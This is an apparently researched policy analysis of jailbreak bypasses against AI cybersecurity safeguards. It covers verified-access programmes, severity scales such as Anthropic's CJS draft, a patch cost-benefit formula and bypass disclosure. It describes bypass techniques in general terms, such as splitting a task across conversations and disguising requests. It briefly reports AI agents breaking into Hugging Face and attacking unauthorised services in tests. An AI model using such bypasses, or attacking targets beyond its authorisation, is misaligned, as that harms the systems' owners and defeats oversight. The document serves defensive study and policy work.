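Redesigning a filter can achieve more than adding training examples because it can change what information the filter receives. For example, a whole family of disguises relied on no filter reading the question and the answer together, and Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both. Similarly, a monitor with access to earlier conversations can detect a task split across them.

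Such an advantage may not last long, as the later history of the exchange classifier shows. Anthropic's red-teamers found no universal bypass of the final version in more than 1,700 hours. In February 2026, the month after Anthropic published that result, AISI developed an automated method for attacking models without access to their internal numbers. CNAS credits this method with starting a period in which bypasses were easier to find. The long test was sound evidence about the attacks its participants knew, but it became much less reassuring once there was a new kind of attack.

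Some fixes close a weakness completely because the fault is in ordinary software. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its biology safeguards that began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, several of them about settings that let harmful material in or out of the product without moderation. Correcting such a setting closes that gap for every prompt. Other reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers or change how it enforced its policies.

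AISI could still find universal bypasses towards the end of those tests, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

In a hypothetical case, if developing a bypass sets off 1,000 warnings and OpenAI bans an account after 20, the attacker needs 50 accounts. If a better classifier doubles the number of warnings and OpenAI lowers the limit to 10, the attacker needs 200. The bypass still exists, but many people who might have used it will give up or get caught. The protection is weaker against a criminal group that can buy stolen accounts in bulk, and it fails once somebody publishes a finished bypass that sets off no warnings.

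### Where experts disagree

Few specialists think any developer could meet the officials' reported demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass. OpenAI expects any deep-learning model to have some universal bypasses, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. Ben Hayum of CNAS also considers every model vulnerable in principle, but thinks good defences can make attacks very difficult.

Researchers disagree more about which defences to rely on. Ball and colleagues think judgement has to be part of the model itself, because filters outside it will always have blind spots. Glukhov and colleagues would put more effort into access controls and monitoring, since they expect any filter to fail against a determined attacker. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to rely on training alone. These positions are compatible in practice, and the large developers already combine all these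 defences.

It is also unclear whether defences can make bypasses hard enough to find. The biology tests of 2025 are encouraging. In cybersecurity, however, skilled testers with inside information needed only hours to find a bypass as late as July 2026, and Astra's better results come from other testers. Cybersecurity may be harder because the safeguards have to allow so much legitimate work that resembles an attack.

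### How the outlook depends on the kind of bypass

A developer can usually block a reported disguise, and many of its variants, without much hindering defenders' work. Redesign can sometimes remove the weakness that a whole family of disguises shares. But attackers can keep inventing new ones, and nothing in the theory or the test results suggests that they will run out. The realistic aim is to make each new disguise slow and risky to develop and quick to patch.

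When ordinary requests have dual-use output, closing the class is easier, because the developer can block the whole task, but it does much more harm to defensive work. OpenAI has nearly done this for proof-of-concept exploits. In its tests of defensive work, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks for users without special access, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5%. Blocking the task stops attackers from getting this help just by asking, but it also stops maintainers who want to know whether a reported flaw is real. The developer can instead allow the task, as Anthropic did in September with finding vulnerabilities in source code. The request then no longer counts as a bypass, although attackers can still make it.

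A narrow patch for bypasses that use ordinary requests is likely to leave variants open. If a classifier blocks one way of asking for a fix and a test, an attacker can use any of the many other ways programmers normally ask for the same thing, without a disguise. An attacker whose disguises stop working may also be able to split the job into ordinary requests. The developer then has to recognise the pattern in the account's history or block the same requests from people maintaining their own code.

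## Can verified access give defenders back what a patch takes away?

Verified access can help when the text of a request doesn't show whether the sender is a maintainer or an attacker. The developer confirms who a person or organisation is and what work they do, then removes some of the blocks on their account. The public model can keep a strict filter because defenders who need more help have another way to get it. The check has to happen outside the conversation, since an attacker can also type a claim of permission.

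Take the earlier example of 5,000 harmless users and 20 attackers who send identical requests. With a filter alone, the developer has to block all 5,000 or let all 20 through. With verified access, it can block the request for the public and allow it for people who have passed the checks. If a share e of the defenders and a share s of the attackers pass, then

wrong blocks = 5,000 × (1 − e)

misses = 20 × s

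If 60% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers pass verification, the developer wrongly blocks 2,000 defenders and lets one attacker through. No filter threshold could achieve that. But if only 1% of the defenders pass, the filter still blocks 4,950 of them. The one attacker who passes may also do more damage than before, because approval gives access to other kinds of help.

### Project Glasswing

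Anthropic began by restricting a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it decided not to release the model to the public because it lacked safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

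Project Glasswing has roughly 200 members, which Anthropic knew was far too few. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's members would make up 0.1% of it.

Those members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic considers it an undercount. It doesn't show how many of the flaws they would have found with a public model, but it leaves little doubt that approved defenders could do serious work with Mythos.

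Other defenders could apply to an older version of the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced blocks only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. So after the July patch, if Fable blocked the work of a defender outside Glasswing, the best they could get was fewer blocks on a less capable model. This lasted 14 weeks, until October 6, when Anthropic merged the two programmes and opened Mythos to approved members at every level.

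### Anthropic's three tiers

The expanded programme has three tiers.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it unlocks** | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
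| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The maintainer of the image parser could apply for the Defense tier as an individual to get help confirming that a long caption crashes the old version. Turning that crash into a working attack would require the Red Team tier. Members use Mythos, Opus or Sonnet with fewer blocks. The programme doesn't include Fable, but Mythos has the same underlying model, so a member loses nothing by switching.

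Some blocks remain even for members. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. It also warns members that its safeguards will still block some work their tier allows.

An individual applicant has to show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm also needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without either can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

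Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying from a personal account in September, before the expansion. The application required an ID check, a short form and a list of public evidence, including van de Meer's blog. Anthropic's safeguards staff then reviewed it. The portal listed basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward) as the uses that approval would unlock. Since October, individuals can apply only for the Defense tier, which doesn't cover penetration testing. Independent researchers have gained access to Mythos, but new applicants can no longer get approval for offensive work on their own.

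### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* scheme also reduces refusals for approved users, but the company trains separate models for the most sensitive work. The scheme set out three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Everyone could use the ordinary model to review and fix code. Verified defenders got more precise safeguards for tasks such as analysing malware and testing software fixes. A third group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. OpenAI put fixing code and testing the fix at different levels, although a careful maintainer does both.

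In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers of Daybreak, its set of security products. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds the specialised models. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others.

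OpenAI's newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5 and is its fourth of the year (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI trains these models to be better at security work and to refuse less of it. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Even Daybreak Red members need further approval to use the model, though OpenAI plans to give them all access.

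Much of what these members gain is probably permission rather than a more capable model. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that the security company Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps. Yet Astra completes hardly any proof-of-concept exploits for people without special access.

Verifying the user doesn't stop the model from attacking the wrong target. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what the researcher has authorised, and tested this by surrounding a hard assignment with other services that were easy to break into. Without safety instructions, its predecessor attacked those services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. This is a very large improvement, although OpenAI built the test itself and real networks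 offer many other ways to attack unauthorised targets.

Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### Getting the results without the model

A defender can also benefit from a strong model without being able to give it instructions. In August, Anthropic began using Mythos 5 for scans in Claude Security, its product for finding flaws in code. A customer chooses the code to scan and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but has no way to ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model.

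This removes most bypasses that depend on what the user types, but an attacker could still use the flaws and fixes that a scan lists. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository. So Anthropic still has to know something about its customers, and it offers these scans only on its Enterprise plan.

Claude Security also helps only with scanning code, so it would not have helped Hugging Face's staff, who needed to reconstruct a break-in from their logs. When a customer starts repairing a flaw interactively, the work goes to the models the customer can normally use, where a classifier may block it.

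Security companies can also build the stronger models into their own products. Under Anthropic's rules, an approved company's staff can use Mythos on a customer's systems if the customer gets only finished work, such as a report. OpenAI also runs a partner programme, which *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) describes as an option for companies that manage security for others. A small hospital could therefore benefit without applying for access itself, if it can pay such a company.

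### Delay and paperwork

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) makes the case against verified access. The blogger, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. Getting an exemption meant waiting days, handing over a passport or ID card and possibly being refused anyway. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open model, to prove the flaw existed, fix it and check the fix.

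In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days, and it now aims for two days for the Defense tier. Two days is reasonable for planned work but far too long during a break-in, so verification helps in an emergency only if the team applied beforehand. The Red Team review takes two weeks or more, and members who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five business days after that. The invented team from earlier, with 60 blocked tasks a week, would have another 120 blocked during a two-week review.

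Faster reviews would only partly address the engineer's complaint. Anthropic tells people they don't need the programme for everyday secure coding, and someone who is wrongly blocked a few times a year is unlikely to submit a passport. A company can apply once and extend Defense access to its programmers who do some security work, so that they don't each have to apply. But the July patch also affected ordinary programmers, many of whom have no reason to think of themselves as security professionals. A more precise classifier would help them more than verified access.

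Classifiers interrupted van de Meer's work several times during the tracing of a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Unlike some other independent researchers, van de Meer still considers the restrictions right and would have worried more if Anthropic had none.

### Giving up some privacy

Members of Anthropic's programme normally have to let the company keep their data, which it uses to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. The risk can be high for security teams, because their requests may contain unfixed flaws in their own products or the contents of a client's network. A thief could use those records to find places to attack.

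Anthropic lets organisations keep an exemption from data retention if they already have one for Fable or Mythos, so the engineer was only partly right to say that applicants lose any exemption. Anthropic is also preparing a way for eligible organisations to store the data on cloud systems they control. Until that is ready, a company that has promised its clients never to store their data with a supplier may have to do without verified access.

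Anthropic has a good reason to insist on keeping records. Someone can pass an identity check and misuse the model months later, and without records the company is unlikely to notice a harmful task split over many conversations.

### Small teams and volunteers

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, but not the open-source projects they depend on, where volunteers have to deal with flaws found by other people's automated tools. O'Shei accepts that a head start for some defenders is welcome, but wants software that can withstand attack once equally capable models are widely available.

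The objection is strongest for offensive work. Individuals cannot get Anthropic's Red Team tier, and its list of security controls, which includes background checks and company-controlled devices, is written for employers. Maintainers have better options for finding and fixing flaws. They can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier, although on the cheapest eligible plan they have to pay for Mythos separately. Anthropic (2026) also offers regular scans by its strongest models, free to open-source projects. Its $35 million fund gives usage credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI invites maintainers to apply for subsidised access.

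None of this gives volunteer maintainers more time. Anthropic considers verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws the bottleneck now that models find so many. A free scan that finds 50 real flaws may be a burden to a project that has one part-time maintainer, unless the scan comes with help fixing them.

### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign defenders face an extra difficulty, because a developer may distrust the country as well as the applicant. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel a member to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but so general that an honest company in a country with an intrusive government can't tell beforehand whether it will qualify. The US government takes part in every review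 for the Specialized tier, so a foreign electricity company's access depends partly on its relations with that government.

Approved members can also lose access through no fault of their own, as they did under the June export controls. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Verified access doesn't give a team what Bianco calls "operational sovereignty", the final say over what its AI may do, so even an approved team has reason to keep a fallback.

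### Stolen and misused accounts

An approved account is worth stealing because it lets a thief skip the guardrails without finding a bypass, so developers check how applicants protect their accounts. Anthropic's Defense tier requires a second proof of identity at login. Members must also replace their API keys (the secret codes that identify their programs to the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From December 15, the tier will no longer allow these long-lived keys, and members will need a login method that resists fake sign-in pages. By default, OpenAI accepts programs' requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, so a thief would also need access to the customer's network.

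These measures do little against a dishonest employee who already has access. Background checks and the limits of 75 and 25 users make such an employee less likely in the upper tiers, and monitoring may catch misuse later. The Defense tier has weaker checks but also unlocks less. A criminal who gained access could get help analysing malware, but exploit development would remain blocked.

### How many defenders have got in

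Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people and organisations have applied for verified access, how many they approved, how long applicants waited, or how many approved accounts they later suspended for misuse. The review times above are Anthropic's targets. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand, which suggests a queue of unknown length.

The two shares in the formula, e and s, are therefore unknown. Anthropic could publish a rough estimate of e by taking the accounts whose defensive work its classifiers block most often and reporting what share have approval. The other share, s, is harder to measure because a successful impostor looks like any other member, but a developer could estimate it by hiring testers to apply under false identities.

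## When is a bypass worth patching?

Patching a bypass often makes the model less useful to defenders, and verified access makes up for this only if they can get it. A developer that learns of a bypass therefore has to judge whether closing it justifies that loss. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was, which helps explain why officials were alarmed by a report that the company considered minor.

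### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is meant to do for bypasses roughly what the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does for software flaws, as was an earlier scheme from 0din.ai, *Jailbreak Evaluation*. An assessor scores each bypass on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
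- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

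Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A bypass could produce exploits that help an expert, but only after weeks of careful prompting. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to pick out those two.

The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical bypass would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

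If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can't lower it, but can raise it if the bypass has already produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if it combines with other open bypasses to create a greater risk. The assessor can also raise the level if the developer can't quickly close the bypass because it relies on a fundamental ability of the model. Moussouris described the Fable bypass in much the same way, so this rule could give a higher severity to the bypasses that are hardest to patch without weakening the model.

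### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell. A bypass that let a model find this logging flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have given attackers something valuable and new. If a bypass gets a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the bypass is CJS-0.

A severity score can therefore go out of date. A patch keeps wrongly blocking some requests even after other tools offer the same capabilities, so a patch that was once worthwhile may stop being so. Developers should rescore old bypasses from time to time and loosen guardrails that no longer prevent much. Anthropic's September decision to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code had this effect, although the company gave a different reason.

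The score also depends on which tools the assessor counts as available. It isn't obvious, for example, whether to count a rival model that could do the task but would normally refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that shared industry practices might help to resolve. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.) Small gains can also accumulate. If each of ten successive models takes attackers 5% further than the one before, no single gain looks alarming, but together they take attackers 63% further.

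### Other ways to rate a bypass

Hayum's June proposal for CNAS also has four axes, which partly match Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | What it covers | Nearest axis in Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the bypass works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth, but only within cybersecurity |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself | None |
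| Unlocks | How dangerous the output is, from capabilities already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponisation |

Depth is a useful addition because serious attacks usually take many exchanges. Anthropic's draft partly covers depth under breadth, since a broad technique is more likely to work at every step of an attack. But a technique can work on many kinds of question and still fail during a long task. When the UK's AI Security Institute extended its Fable bypass from single exchanges to longer tasks, the bypass became more dangerous in a way that Anthropic's scale might not capture.

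Hayum also wants the government, not the developer, to assess each reported bypass. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the bypass and its variants, try it on other developers' models, and then rate it. Testing the variants would help prevent a misleadingly low score, since a technique might look harmless only because the people who reported it had tried it on easy tasks.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for rating bypasses. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Anthropic's draft also includes all three criteria, which suggests that the industry is moving towards agreement on what to measure, though not yet on who should measure it.

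### Scoring the June bypass

Here is how the Fable 5 bypass might score on Anthropic's scale. The scores are a reading of the public evidence, not Anthropic's own.

| Axis | Likely score | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker public models could produce the same results | Evidence that the technique works on difficult, unfamiliar code, or that it opened the full abilities of Mythos, as officials said |
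| Breadth | Low but above zero, because it worked on several flaws but for one kind of task | Evidence that it also works for tasks other than fixing and testing code |
| Ease of weaponisation | Middling, because the requests were ordinary but people assembled the test scripts by hand | Evidence that the model wrote a usable exploit with little help |
| Discoverability | High, because programmers ask for fixes every day and the press had described the technique | Little, since the score is already high |

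Discoverability would have been harder to score in the first few days. Amazon had apparently kept the technique confidential, which suggests a zero, but under Anthropic's draft, a technique also gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

A capability gain of zero makes the bypass CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The dispute over how much of the exploit the model wrote therefore doesn't affect the level, so long as every other model could write it too. The bypass would be rated higher only if the technique could have given attackers something that weaker models couldn't. The experiment Mowshowitz proposed, with real software that only Mythos could break, would have tested this directly.

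The zero rule makes the scale very sensitive to the capability gain score. Suppose the other three axes add up to seven points. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor ignores all seven, but if it is one, the total is eight. Two reasonable assessors who differ by one point on capability gain could therefore put the same bypass at very different levels. The draft also leaves unclear whether an assessor could still raise a bypass above CJS-0 on the discretionary grounds after the scoring has stopped.

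If CJS-0 is right, the bypass hardly needed a patch for security reasons. But the patch probably helped persuade the government to let Fable back, which was a good enough reason to make it.

### Weighing prevented attacks against lost work

Severity scales estimate how much a bypass helps attackers, but not how much legitimate work a patch would block. It may therefore be worth patching a fairly minor bypass that disguises a request, but not a more serious one that uses ordinary requests.

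A developer should patch when the attacks it actually prevents outweigh the defensive work lost:

A × b × u × h > N × w × c

On the left, A is the number of malicious attempts that use the bypass, b is the share the patch blocks, u is the share of blocked attackers who have no substitute model, and h is the average harm an attempt would do. On the right, N is the number of legitimate requests, w is the extra share the patch wrongly blocks, and c is the average harm from a wrong block.

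As a hypothetical example, suppose users send a million legitimate requests, and a patch blocks 99 of 100 malicious attempts but also wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the legitimate requests, or 10,000. If only one attacker in ten lacks a substitute, the patch prevents only about 10 of those attempts, with roughly 1,000 legitimate requests wrongly blocked for each one prevented.

Whether 1,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much harm the blocks and the attacks do. If a programmer loses ten minutes to each wrong block, 1,000 of them take up about 167 hours, or a month of one person's work. A ransomware attack on a hospital does far more damage than that. But if only one attempt in 100 would have led to a successful attack, preventing one attack takes about 16,700 hours, or eight years of one person's work, and the decision is much less clear.

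Wrong blocks can also lead to attacks. If one wrong block in 1,000 leaves a flaw open that somebody later exploits, the 10,000 blocks result in 10 attacks. The patch then prevents no attacks overall, even if every malicious attempt it stopped would have succeeded.

A developer can often choose between a crude patch now and a more precise one later. Suppose the crude patch wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and two weeks of work would produce a classifier that blocks the same attacks but only 0.1% of legitimate requests. The precise patch would cause about 100 wrong blocks for each attempt it prevented, instead of 1,000.

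| Harm of an average attempt, measured in wrong blocks | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about 100 | Don't patch |
| Between about 100 and 1,000 | Wait for the precise patch |
| More than about 1,000 | Use the crude patch now and replace it later |

Anthropic plans something like the last option for the most severe bypasses, such as one that criminals are already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Hayum also points out a possible response besides changing the model. If a bypass lets more people attack a certain kind of system, the government can help secure those systems.

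### When attackers have another model

The share of attackers without a substitute, u, has a large effect on the result and is hard to measure. The next table varies u and keeps the other numbers from the example the same.

| Attackers without a substitute | Malicious attempts prevented | Wrong blocks per prevented attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10,100 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,010 |
| 50% | 50 | 202 |
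| 100% | 99 | 101 |

u is probably low for many tasks, because attackers can turn to open models, and other companies' hosted models may also be easy to bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass four leading models reliably. In July, the testers found no universal bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 on either. But SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost only $58 to bypass in every field they tested, and $24 in cybersecurity alone.

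An attacker refused by Fable could therefore spend $24 to bypass Grok instead. For simple work, such as finding a well-known type of flaw, Grok would probably be good enough. But FAR.AI's prices measure how easy it is to bypass a model, not how much its help is worth. An attacker who needs an exploit that only the best models can build has no substitute at any price, so u should be much higher for difficult tasks.

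Defenders can switch models too, which reduces the harm of each wrong block. If the blocked task is easy, the patch has little effect either way, because both sides can get the same help elsewhere. But switching is often harder for defenders. A bank's programmers may not be allowed to send its code to an unapproved model, while a criminal has no such rules. So a patch can hinder defenders more than attackers, even when other models would be equally useful to both.

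Patching is most justified when the possible harm is severe. A small chance of preventing an attack on a power grid may be worth interrupting many coding sessions. The case is also strong when the model can do something new, because a bypass then gives attackers a large capability gain that they can't yet get elsewhere. Developers shouldn't assume that the bypass itself will weaken the model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the most capable Claude model they tested lost an average of only 7.7% of its performance on biology questions when bypassed.

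A narrow bypass may also lead to a wider one, as when government testers turned a weak bypass of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one. In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody widens the bypass into one that would enable another 1,000 harmful attempts. The expected number of attempts the patch prevents then rises from about 10 to about 60, and the number of wrong blocks per prevented attempt falls from 1,000 to about 170. This assumes that the patch would also stop the wider version, which is doubtful if it covers only the reported technique.

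The availability of other models is also a poor reason for the industry as a whole to leave a bypass unpatched. If four models can all do the same harmful task, patching one prevents very little because users can switch to another, so each developer can argue that its own patch would be pointless. Yet a lot of harm could be prevented if all four were patched. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, based entirely on defences that some developers already use. The standard would help with this problem among hosted models, but developers can't recall open models that people have already downloaded.

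### Reporting a bypass

A developer can assess only the bypasses it knows about, and researchers have often had nowhere good to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a bypass. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded bypasses from their programmes for ordinary security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests models for several developers and reports that even its own findings lead to disputes over severity.

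Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 is unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber bypass without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same bypass to other developers, but the programme doesn't pay them. Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for bypasses related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign agreements that can bar them from discussing a bypass even after it is patched. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown, not to a difference in risk.

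Freedom to tell other developers is important because, if a technique works on several models and only one developer hears about it, attackers can move to the other models. Telling all the developers at once lets them patch together, which leaves far fewer attackers with a substitute. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members for this kind of purpose, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

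They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules that outsiders can't see. A developer has a reason to understate severity, since admitting to a universal bypass is embarrassing. Under political pressure, it may instead have a reason to patch something trivial to look responsive, even though this harms its users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's severity scale as a step towards common rules, and suggest that researchers should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would include the decision in published statistics.

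In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and set a limited period of secrecy while the developers prepare patches. Ordinary software has had an organisation like this, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is still at an early stage, and developers aren't required to respond.
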